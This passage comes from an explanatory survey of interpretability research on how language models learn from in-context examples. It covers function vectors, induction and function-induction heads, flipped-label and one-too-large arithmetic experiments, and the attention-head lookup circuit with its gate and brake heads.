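For example, if the shuffled prompt gave "small" a probability of 0.10 and replacing one head's output raised it to 0.25, that head's effect would be 0.15. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads. They used the same heads for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ between tasks, so each task has its own vector.

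Shuffled answers, unlike flipped sentiment labels, give no rule for new inputs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives the example of a translation prompt in which "dog" becomes "gato" and "cat" becomes "perro". This swap doesn't determine the answer for "horse".

Todd and colleagues tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

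| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Including the other queries gave similar results. The vector worked better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because they still show the format and the kind of answer to give.

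The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% with it.

A function vector does more than make certain words likelier. Todd and colleagues built a substitute for the antonym vector that had the same top 100 words under the logit lens. Without examples in the prompt, the original scored 48% and the substitute 5%. A substitute that matched the original across the whole vocabulary scored 40%. The English–French vector decoded to nonsense but still produced translations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) likewise argues that function vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens can't decode them. Vectors added in the last layers had almost no effect, so function vectors seem to work by triggering computations in the layers that follow.

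### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Earlier research attributed in-context learning mainly to induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It scored induction heads by how strongly they attended to the right token in repeated random sequences, and function-vector heads using Todd and colleagues' method.

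In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of heads by induction score were also in the top 2% by function-vector score. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the top heads on either score ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Disabling induction heads could therefore do damage simply because some of them also carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads lowered accuracy much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

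The method selects function-vector heads for their effect on right answers, which might seem to guarantee part of this result. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and measuring accuracy on another. But all the tasks had correct examples, so the experiment doesn't show which heads matter when the labels are flipped.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had first behaved like induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop function-vector heads, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

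### How the examples add up

A function vector averages over many prompts, which hides the contribution of each example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a separate vector for each prompt, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They then restricted the last token's attention to one example and the query, and extracted a vector for that example alone. The full vector was close to a weighted sum of these parts:

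*v* ≈ *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ.

The average cosine similarity between the real vector and the sum was at least 0.925 (1 means they point in the same direction). Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples also reproduced most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

Some of this additivity is expected, because an attention head's output is already a weighted average over the positions it attends to. It is more informative that one set of weights, fitted across many prompts, worked well for all of them, because this means each position in the prompt makes a fairly stable contribution.

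The weights can also depend on the examples' content. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule. In a past-tense task, for example, "put → put" also fits the rule of copying the input, while "go → went" doesn't. In one set of prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. When the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another, those three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples, close to their 30% share of the examples. With normal attention, they received 61%.

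This fits the Bayesian account well, since an example that is equally likely under two rules provides no evidence for either. But adding vectors isn't equivalent to adding log-odds, because later layers process the vector nonlinearly, so doubling an example's contribution doesn't necessarily double its effect on the margin.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derived an exact formula for what the demonstrations do to a single head:

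*u* = *w* *u*′ + *b*.

Here *u* is the head's output, *u*′ is what its output would be if it placed no attention on the demonstrations, *b* is what it reads from them, and *w* is the share of its attention left for the rest of the prompt. If a head places 40% of its attention on the demonstrations, for example, *w* is 0.6. Demonstrations therefore both add information and weaken what the head reads from the query, while a function vector can only add information. Xiong and colleagues averaged *w* and *b* over a set of queries and applied both in prompts without examples. Across eight tasks and four models, this worked better overall than inserting fixed vectors.

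### Whether instructions produce the same vector

A user can also describe a task in words. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Their uninformative prompts contained unrelated text or instructions for other tasks instead of shuffled examples. In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%.

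The instructions and demonstrations mostly relied on different heads. Their top-20 lists shared seven heads in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Adding the vectors from both usually worked better than adding one. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the improvement came from a stronger intervention rather than extra information.

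Kossen and colleagues told the model that the labels were flipped, but this didn't make flipped labels as easy for it as normal ones. Partly separate mechanisms for instructions and demonstrations might help explain why. However, Davidson and colleagues studied instructions and demonstrations for the same ordinary tasks, so their results don't show how a model combines an instruction with its prior.

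### Where one vector is not enough

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like one artificial demonstration, made by blending the real ones. In the paper's simplified transformer, one demonstration can only teach a rank-one linear map, meaning one whose outputs all lie along a single direction.

A rank-one map can't do most two-way swaps, because all its outputs lie along a single direction. If it turns *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x*, then *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying the map twice multiplies *x* by *c*² and must return *x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. The map can therefore copy *x* or reverse its sign, but it can't swap *x* with an unrelated vector.

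Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt.

| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Switch to the other case | 100% | 55% |
| Antonyms, in either direction | 83% | 73% |

On the switching task, the vector produced the right letter, but its case was almost random. Results were much better for antonyms, which fits the theory if opposites differ roughly by a sign. The experiment shows that a single vector can miss part of what a model learns from examples.

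The argument by Dong and colleagues doesn't rule out a vector for flipped sentiment labels, at least when there are only two labels. Flipping the labels isn't a two-way swap, because the inputs are reviews and the outputs are labels. If praise and complaint lie at opposite ends of one direction inside the network, the flipped rule only has to reverse the sign.

Numerical functions are a harder test of learning, because a researcher can draw a new one at random for each prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models trained from scratch on such problems form task vectors, though noisy ones. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that function vectors and a related method failed on random linear functions and small neural networks. The paper's own method, which learns a separate weight for every attention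 head, succeeded.

That contrast is hard to interpret because Saglam and colleagues used prompts longer than any the model had seen in training, where its in-context learning breaks down, and tested whether a vector could repair that learning. The older vectors may have failed because of the unfamiliar length, even if they contained the function, and the new vector may have succeeded by helping the model use the examples still in the prompt.

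### Selecting or learning

The model could already do most of the tasks in these experiments. GPT-J had learned in training that the opposite of "big" is "small", so it only had to learn from the ten examples that the user wanted opposites. The usual score for attention heads also rewards recovering the ordinary right answer, which the prior would give once the task was identified. A vector that only selected a known task could therefore pass nearly all of these tests.

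In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) tried to separate the two possibilities inside the network. They looked for recognition heads, whose output points towards the set of labels in the prompt, and learning heads, whose output favours the right label over the others. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3 8B with seven classification datasets.

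Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the same number of learning heads reduced valid answers by only about 10% but cut accuracy by about 30%. The two groups of heads therefore seem to have different functions. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads had little effect. The model still had to recognize the new labels, so it probably used other heads to do this.

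They then built a vector from each group. Without any examples, the vector from the recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level of ordinary in-context learning, while the vector from the learning heads helped less. For these classification tasks, a successful vector may do little more than indicate which words to answer with, because the model can already distinguish praise from complaint and has learned the usual label for each. If the labels were flipped, the same vector would presumably produce the wrong answer.

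When the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, the result reversed, and the vector from the learning heads improved the reviews more. This task had no fixed set of labels to recognize, so what a vector must carry depends on the task.

Vectors can also carry rules more abstract than a set of labels. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. The answer depends on the items in each query, so the vector can't contain it. When the researchers disabled nine later heads that read out the answer, accuracy fell to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB. The vector apparently identifies the rule, but the model still needs those heads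 to apply it.

Flipped labels would provide a clearer test than any of these tasks. Researchers could extract a vector from film reviews with flipped labels, counting the flipped label as correct when they score the attention heads. They could then add the vector to a prompt with one new review and no examples. The model would give the flipped label if the vector carried the flipped rule, and the normal label if it carried only the task and its two label words.

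Bigelow and colleagues come closer to this test than the studies of ordinary tasks, because their financial-news experiment steered the model between the normal labels and the flipped ones. Their formula fit those results closely, which shows that a vector can shift the balance between the two rules, but not that it contains the whole flipped rule. For instance, if one label is more common than the others, the vector could work partly by promoting the word that replaces it.

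Even a vector that reliably flipped labels could be a combination of things the model already knew. Todd and colleagues made a function vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by adding the vectors for copying the last item and for naming the first country's capital, then subtracting the vector for copying the first item. GPT-J scored 60% on this task with the combined vector and no examples, compared with 32% with ten examples and no vector. A flipped-label vector might similarly combine "judge the sentiment" with "give the opposite". In that case, the model would have learned from the examples only to use the two together.

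## Whether examples can install a rule that contradicts knowledge

A model that follows flipped labels may have learned a new rule, or it may still judge each review as usual and then change the answer. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart with film reviews because there are only two possible answers. Arithmetic allows a clearer test because every new question can have a different answer.

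### Sums that are one too large

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* gave models sums whose answers were too large by one, such as "4+3=8" and "3+2=6", then asked them to complete a new sum. For "1+0=", the answer would be 2 under the examples' rule instead of the usual 1. The paper used 100 test cases, each with 32 examples and numbers up to 999. The answer to the last sum never appeared as an answer in the examples, so the models couldn't copy it.

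All six models (7 to 14 billion parameters) learned the rule to some extent and did better with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight. Gemma 2 9B learned more slowly, scoring 33% on single-digit sums with four examples and 86% with sixteen.

By comparison, the Llama 3.1 8B base model tested by Krishna Kumar followed flipped labels on only 63% of film reviews after eight examples, though the prompt also included an instruction to classify them normally. Another possible reason for the lower rate, on the Bayesian account, is that each flipped label is much weaker evidence for a different rule than each false sum. People disagree about films, so a review labelled the wrong way is merely unlikely, whereas "4+3=8" is almost impossible under ordinary addition.

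Adding two numbers and adding 1 to a number are both familiar tasks, so the model only had to learn from the examples to do one after the other.

### How the network adds the extra one

The researchers traced the rule through Gemma 2 9B with path patching. This is a form of activation patching that lets a copied activation affect only a chosen later part of the network, so it can show which parts pass information to which. Comparing prompts with correct sums and prompts with sums one too large, they found three groups of attention heads:

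- **Previous-token heads** (eight heads) work at the answers in the examples. After "1+1=", the network has already prepared the answer 2, but the next token is 3. At the 3, these heads attend to the equals sign just before it, which seems to let the network register the difference.
- **Function-induction heads** (six heads) work at the final equals sign. They attend to the answers in the examples and write the "+1" into the residual stream.
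- **Consolidation heads** (four heads) are in the last two layers and seem to combine the results.

Ordinary induction heads copy a token, whereas the function-induction heads appear to copy an operation.

To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with the outputs those heads produce when the same question follows examples of correct sums. Accuracy on the false rule fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

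The replacement outputs could also have added support for the ordinary sum, but another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to prompts with no addition in them, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". The model would normally answer 3, but the added outputs together favoured 4. Each head contributed a different part of the effect. For example, one promoted the next number, another promoted all larger digits, and a third suppressed the original number.

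The network therefore seems to compute the usual sum and then correct it. The same three groups of heads appear in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and, less clearly, Mistral 7B. In Llama 2, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, near the end of the network, as one would expect if the network has to compute the sum before correcting it. The heads that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors in the same model come before layer 20. The claim that the network registers the difference is less certain than the rest, because it is based mainly on where the heads attend.

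A model that corrects an old answer should have trouble when the required correction varies from question to question. One could still call the sum plus the correction a new rule, since it gives the right answer to questions the model hasn't seen.

### Corrections that depend on the question

The same six heads also help with other shifts, including adding two to a sum, moving a letter two places along the alphabet, and giving the next letter in a multiple-choice test. Replacing their outputs made the model much worse at all of these tasks, and it gave many of the ordinary answers instead. Disabling the heads to stop a model from following false examples would therefore also damage useful abilities, such as working with simple ciphers. The model still gave some correct answers in the cipher and multiple-choice tasks, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

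Base-8 addition is harder. In base 8 the number after 7 is written 10, so 13 + 35 is 50 rather than 48. A model could find the base-8 answer by correcting the ordinary sum, but the correction depends on the last digits. The researchers tested 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 examples per prompt.

| Sum of the last digits | Example | Ordinary sum | Base-8 sum | Digits corrected properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
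| Below 8 | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 (no change) | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 (both digits change) | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 (last digit changes) | 14% |

When the base-8 answer differed from the base-10 sum, the model usually gave the base-10 sum. It had learned little of base-8 addition, although it would have scored well on a test made up mostly of sums like 60 + 16, which is 76 in both bases. The model could learn from examples to add one every time, but it mostly did not learn when to correct the sum.

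With two labels, a model can follow a flipped rule by always giving the other label, but with more labels, the correct replacement depends on which label it would normally give. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the label required by the new rule 53% of the time on film reviews, but only 21% of the time on news articles with four topics. This is consistent with the rule being harder to follow when the replacement depends on the usual label, though the gap may also arise because eight examples show each of four topics only about twice.

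Extracted vectors show a similar contrast. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten examples of finding either the negating word in a sentence (such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often") or the words it applies to ("call customer service often"). They then tried to replace the examples with a function vector or a task vector, using only sentences that the model got right with examples.

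At the best layers, the vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the negating word, but only between 0 and 50% for finding the words it applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be harder for a vector to produce. But GPT-J also did badly when it only had to give the last word of the phrase, so length can't be the whole explanation. Nothing in this experiment contradicts the model's training, but the results suggest that a single vector carries a simple operation more easily than one that depends on the structure of each sentence.

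### The old judgement under a new name

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) describes classification as a similar two-step process. An inference function computes the answer, and a verbalization function turns it into one of the label words in the prompt. If this is right, the inference function should be the same whether the labels are "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog".

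They tested this with pairs of prompts about whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose that the first prompt uses "true" and "false", and the model is about to answer "true". The second prompt has a different test question and uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false, and the model is about to answer "dog". The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. The output shows how far the first run had got by that layer:

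| Output of the second run | What the copied state contains | Layers in Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | no usable answer yet | mostly 1–17 |
| "cat" | the answer, but not yet its name | mostly 18–20 |
| "true" | the answer and its name | increasingly from 21 |

At layers 18 to 20, nearly every set of labels produced the predicted word ("cat" in this example) at least 70% of the time. The same general sequence appeared in Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and in tasks on film reviews and news topics.

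Tao and colleagues note that the copied state might instead describe only the first test question, leaving the second run to work out the answer. To check, they had the first run do a different task on the same kind of text, such as detecting negation. The second run had no examples of that task, yet in all but one setting the first run's answer carried over more often than chance. The rates varied a good deal, and the researchers consider the result weaker evidence than the main experiment.

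In the news task, some of the copied states made the model produce words such as "science" and "technology", which were not labels in either prompt. The usual label was "sci/tech", so at this stage the network seems to represent the unnamed answer by something close to its ordinary meaning.

With flipped labels, the model may still recognise praise and call it "negative". This is only a prediction, because the experiments used unrelated labels, but the same method could test it. Researchers could copy a middle-layer state from a normal prompt with a favourable review into a flipped prompt with an unfavourable one, which the model would otherwise label "positive". The answer should change to "negative" if flipping changes only the naming, and stay "positive" if it changes the judgement itself.

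Other evidence supports renaming. Halawi and colleagues found that correct and flipped labels gave about the same accuracy in the early layers. Gao and Gao describe attention heads that match the new review to examples of the same class and copy their label, which would work with any labels. But a model doesn't always have an old judgement to rename. In the private-message test by Kossen and colleagues, the models had none about the two writers.

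### Which heads a flip would have to change

The measurements by Yang and colleagues help narrow down where a flip would have to take effect. They score a recognition head by how much of its output, *a*, lies in the space spanned by the output vectors of the label words. For two labels, the score for a learning head is

*a* · (*u*\_correct − *u*\_wrong) / length of *a* within that space,

where *u* is a label's output vector. Exchanging the labels reverses the sign of the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. Recognition heads could therefore do exactly the same job with flipped labels. The learning heads would have to reverse their effect, or other heads would have to outweigh them.

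Yang and colleagues also found that recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend mainly to the new question. Learning heads could therefore be a source of the model's old judgement of a new review, although earlier layers may already have mixed information from the examples into its representation. The researchers didn't test flipped labels, so we don't know which happens.

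*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) divides in-context learning differently, into recognising the type of task and learning a specific pairing. To transfer the type of task, Kim copied the output of late MLP layers from a prompt pairing names with foods into one pairing names with sports. Food words became more likely in every trial. To transfer a specific pairing, Kim copied the whole residual stream at one late layer of OPT-1.3B from a prompt pairing Tim with basketball into one pairing Tim with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" 62% of the time.

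Kim concludes that the two mechanisms are separate, but the 100% and the 62% measure different things. The 100% counts any shift towards a large group of food words, while the 62% counts only cases where one particular word comes first. Kim would also need evidence that each intervention affects only one mechanism, and copying the whole residual stream could easily affect both.

The paper's claim that strong priors resist new pairings is also weakly supported. Transfers failed more often when the answer they had to displace was already probable. But a model doesn't learn in training which sport Tim plays, so in this test the prompt probably made that answer likely. A separate analysis gives a success rate of 83.3% for tasks with strong priors and 41.7% for those with weak ones, but elsewhere the paper swaps the two figures. The first version makes more sense, because the main tasks include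 naming capitals and opposites, where the examples agree with what the model learned in training. These experiments therefore can't show whether examples can override a fact the model has learned.

### Old meanings that persist

Wang's *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) did set up a conflict, using a definition instead of examples. One prompt stated that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. Wang measured the margin between "forest" and "hospital", then replaced "doctor" with a word that has no strong link to either, such as "class". If the definition had completely replaced the old meaning, the margin should be the same for both words.

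The old meaning of the redefined word did matter. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, "forest" led "hospital" by 16.8 nats when the glossary redefined "class" but by only 8.0 when it redefined "doctor". Even 8 nats makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so a test of accuracy would have missed the effect. All 11 model versions showed interference from the old meaning, averaging between 1.3 and 2.7 nats over many such items.

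The size of the interference is informative too. Except when the new meaning was the word's opposite, interference increased with the model's ordinary preference for the old associate. But across all the items, each extra nat of preference added only about 0.1 nats of interference. If the definition simply added support for the new meaning and left the old preference untouched, one would expect something closer to a full nat. The definition therefore seems to weaken the old association as well, though not to remove it. (Differences in how common the words are make this comparison approximate.)

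Wang then looked for activations that could undo the interference in five small models, using definitions such as "small means big". Copying activations from the neutral prompt at three words (the word being defined, its new meaning and the later mention of the defined word) restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. Part of this is unsurprising, because copying early activations at the defined word nearly replaces the word itself.

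In a variation, the activation for the new meaning came from a different definition. The old answer still became less likely, but the new answer lost even more support. The network must therefore keep the word connected to the right new meaning as well as suppress the old one.

### New structure that goes unused

A model can also represent something new without being able to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long sequence in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. As the sequence went on, the models' internal vectors for neighbouring words became more similar, until the arrangement of the vectors reflected the grid.

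The researchers then gave examples of a simple rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters mostly failed, scoring about 40% at best, on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's position, some of the models scored above 75% on that grid, so they could learn the rule but couldn't reliably apply it to a layout they had worked out for themselves. The vectors also reflected the grid less clearly when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule.

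GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025 that write out intermediate steps, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt gave the positions.

The same gap could exist with flipped labels. A model might call every favourable review "negative" without having adopted a new meaning for the word. A test could give it flipped examples and then ask it to *write* a "negative" review. If it wrote praise, the examples would have changed how it uses the word beyond labelling. If it wrote a complaint, the new rule would apply only to labelling.

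## How a flipped-label prompt is processed, step by step

If flipped labels change only the name that a model gives to its usual judgement, the network needs a way to look up the new name. Gao and Gao traced such a lookup through three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). They did most of this work with arbitrary labels such as foo and bar, then used ordinary words as labels, and finally swapped those words.

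Their prompts list sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and end with a new sentence and an arrow. The model answers at that last arrow. Suppose a prompt has six favourable reviews labelled "foo" and six unfavourable ones labelled "bar", then ends with "Dull from the first scene". In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, five groups of attention heads do most of the work of reaching "bar":

| Group | Number of heads | Layers | What they do |
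|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat detectors | 16 | 1–9 | mark labels that have appeared before |
| Writers | about 20 | 10–23 | store each review's class at the label after it |
| Query heads | 2 | 22 and 23 | represent the new review's class at the last arrow |
| Readers | about 90 | mainly 21–29 | find labels with a matching class and copy them |
| Brakes | 24 | 22–34 | push against the most recent label |

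### What a label token stores

By the end of the prompt, the residual stream at each label token encodes both the label and the class of the review before it. An attention head can therefore match on the class through its keys, which determine where it attends, and copy the label through its values, which determine what information it retrieves.

To test where the name is stored, the researchers swapped foo and bar throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. They then ran the original prompt, replacing only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 with those from the swapped prompt. This produced 86% of the full change in the margin. Replacing the keys and values in every layer produced all of it, but that would happen even in an untrained transformer, because the two prompts differ nowhere else. Gao and Gao point this out and rely on the partial replacements.

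To test where the class is stored, researchers replaced one review with a review of the opposite kind and kept its label. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Copying only the keys of the eight most selective reader heads from the altered prompt lowered it by 0.55 nats, while copying only their values raised it by 0.10. Using a different review of the same kind changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the label token passes on the review's class and little else about it.

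The evidence for the writer heads is weaker. The top twenty together accounted for 64% to 92% of the effect, but no single one accounted for more than 5%, and disabling six of them did no more damage than disabling six random heads.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, found a similar storage step in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They counted the heads that copy a sentence's content into its label token and got almost the same number whether the label was right or wrong. This suggests that when labels are flipped, the network copies the content of a positive sentence into the label "negative" about as readily as it would into "positive".

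However, when Cho and colleagues cut this connection, which runs from the token just before the label (such as a colon), throughout Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, from 69%. The writers that Gao and Gao describe may have provided another route, since they attend to the words of the review.

### Matching the new review

The network also has to classify the new review. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the two query heads with outputs from a prompt ending in a review of the opposite kind, the margin moved 40% of the way to that prompt's answer. Doing the same with random pairs of heads moved it less than 4% of the way.

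The readers then compare this class with the classes stored at the labels. Disabling the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, roughly the whole margin on those prompts, while disabling twenty random heads made almost no difference. In a separate test, copying in the twenty readers' outputs from a prompt with the opposite answer reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two prompts. Some of the information the readers collect affects the answer directly, and the rest passes through later attention heads and MLP layers.

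No single reader is essential. The researchers say there are so many because each head's output is weak. None adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads. But weak output can't be the only reason. Disabling seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half of that, so the seventeen must supply something the three lack.

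An earlier study of foo and bar prompts, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024), identified just 12 important attention heads in Llama-7B and 12 in GPT-J. Disabling them cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. The study also found that the values supply the label and that attention largely determines which label the model predicts.

Those heads contain less of the lookup than the accuracy figure suggests. Six of the heads promoted "foo" and six promoted "bar". In Llama-7B, disabling the "foo" heads reduced accuracy to nearly zero when "foo" was the correct answer but raised it from 89% to 99% when "bar" was correct. The model had mostly lost the ability to answer "foo". The experiment therefore shows which heads promote each word, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer tell the two classes apart.

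### A formula for the readers

Gao and Gao used the softmax function, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one, to predict how much attention a reader gives to the matching labels. With the terms that can't be separately estimated combined into one constant, their formula is

*m* = *n* e^*L* / (*n* e^*L* + (*N* − *n*) + *c*).

Here *m* is the share of attention on matching labels, *N* is the number of demonstrations and *n* is the number whose class matches. *L* is how much higher the head scores a matching label than a non-matching one. The constant *c* accounts for the rest of the prompt.

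Suppose a reader has *L* = 3 and *c* = 45. With twelve demonstrations and two classes, six labels match and receive 70% of the reader's attention. With six classes, only two labels match, and they receive 42%. The most selective readers in Qwen3-4B showed a similar drop, from 60–80% to about 45%.

The formula is true by definition if every matching label has the same score, so the test is whether constants fitted to some prompts predict the share on others. On the twelve-demonstration prompts used for fitting, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. The same constants predicted the share fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class, and the typical error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

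The formula failed on longer prompts. The researchers had set a typical error below 0.07 as the standard for success with eighteen demonstrations, but the errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. For over 90% of the heads, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels. One reader head gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine. If the rest of the formula had stayed the same, that share should have risen to about 25%.

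Each reader seems to give a nearly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, so adding examples mostly splits that total into smaller shares. This could be one reason each additional example helps less than the last, although the researchers can't explain why the total is nearly fixed.

### The gate

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied an earlier label would usually be wrong. In Qwen3-4B, the readers copy much more when at least one label has appeared twice. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. It can retrieve even a label that appears only once if other labels repeat.

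The repeat detectors first attend from each label to earlier copies of it. Other heads collect the result at the last arrow, where it appears as a single direction in the residual stream. Prompts score about +18 along this direction if they contain repeated labels and about −21 if they don't. Disabling the sixteen detectors lowered the score for prompts with repeated labels to −0.3, about half the distance to −21, so some other part of the network must also contribute.

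A head's attention must add up to one, so even when a reader has nothing to copy, its attention has to go somewhere, and most of it goes to the first token of the prompt. The repeat signal lowers that token's score relative to the matching labels. When the researchers added the signal to prompts without repeated labels, this relative score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers, which reduced the ratio of attention on the first token to attention on the matching labels by a factor of between 6 and 38.

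Adding or removing this gate signal changes the answer, but how the signal reaches the answer is only partly known. Keeping it from reaching the twenty readers removed only a quarter to a third of its effect on the margin. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which gave one of the demonstrated labels on 67% of the prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Llama and SmolLM3, disabling the repeat detectors moved the signal in the expected direction but did not remove the gate's effect on the answer as cleanly as it did in Qwen.

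To find out why a gate develops, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on versions of a similar task. When copying a matching label was always correct, none of six models developed a gate. In another version, a label could be predicted only if labels repeated in the prompt. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed a gate. This is good evidence that a gate arises when copying is sometimes a mistake.

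Gao and Gao suggest that such a gate might help determine whether a model uses its context at all. But the gate probably doesn't determine whether the model follows flipped labels, because it responds to repetition rather than to whether the labels make sense, and flipped labels repeat just as often as normal ones. It also seems unlikely to explain the capitals prompt, where London appears only once and models often copy it anyway.

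### The brakes

The readers favour recent labels, scoring the last one 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first. The brakes counteract this by making the model less likely to output the last label. Disabling all 24 brakes made the model lean towards the most recent label and raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it. Disabling 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats.

The increase in the average margin suggests that the brakes do more than correct for the order of the examples. If they affected only the last label, disabling them should raise the margin when that label is right and lower it when it is wrong, leaving the average about the same. They may also suppress copied words in general, as the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 do.

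Yu and Ananiadou trace the preference for recent labels to positional information in the attention scores. Removing this information from the 12 heads they studied reduced the variation in accuracy between orders by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J. In Qwen3-4B, even with the components that act as brakes intact, rearranging the demonstrations moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

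Fine-tuning on longer prompts didn't strengthen the brakes, though Gao and Gao expected it to because favouring recent labels does more harm in longer prompts. After 400 training steps, disabling the brakes had about the same effect in models trained on long prompts (1.32 nats) as in models trained on short ones (1.44). We still don't know what determines the brakes' strength.

### When the labels are flipped

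Suppose the twelve reviews have flipped labels. The writers store "unfavourable" beside each "positive". For the review of the dull film, the readers find the labels with a matching class and copy "positive". The lookup works as it did for foo and bar, and no step has to detect that the labels are flipped. But the ordinary meaning of the label words also affects the answer, and it favours "negative".

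Gao and Gao write R for the demonstrations' effect on the margin and P for the effect of word meaning, the same two effects that the sum-and-difference method separates. With normal labels they agree, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

normal margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P.

In SmolLM3 and Llama, as in Qwen3-4B, R and P were about equally strong, so they nearly cancelled out when the labels were flipped.

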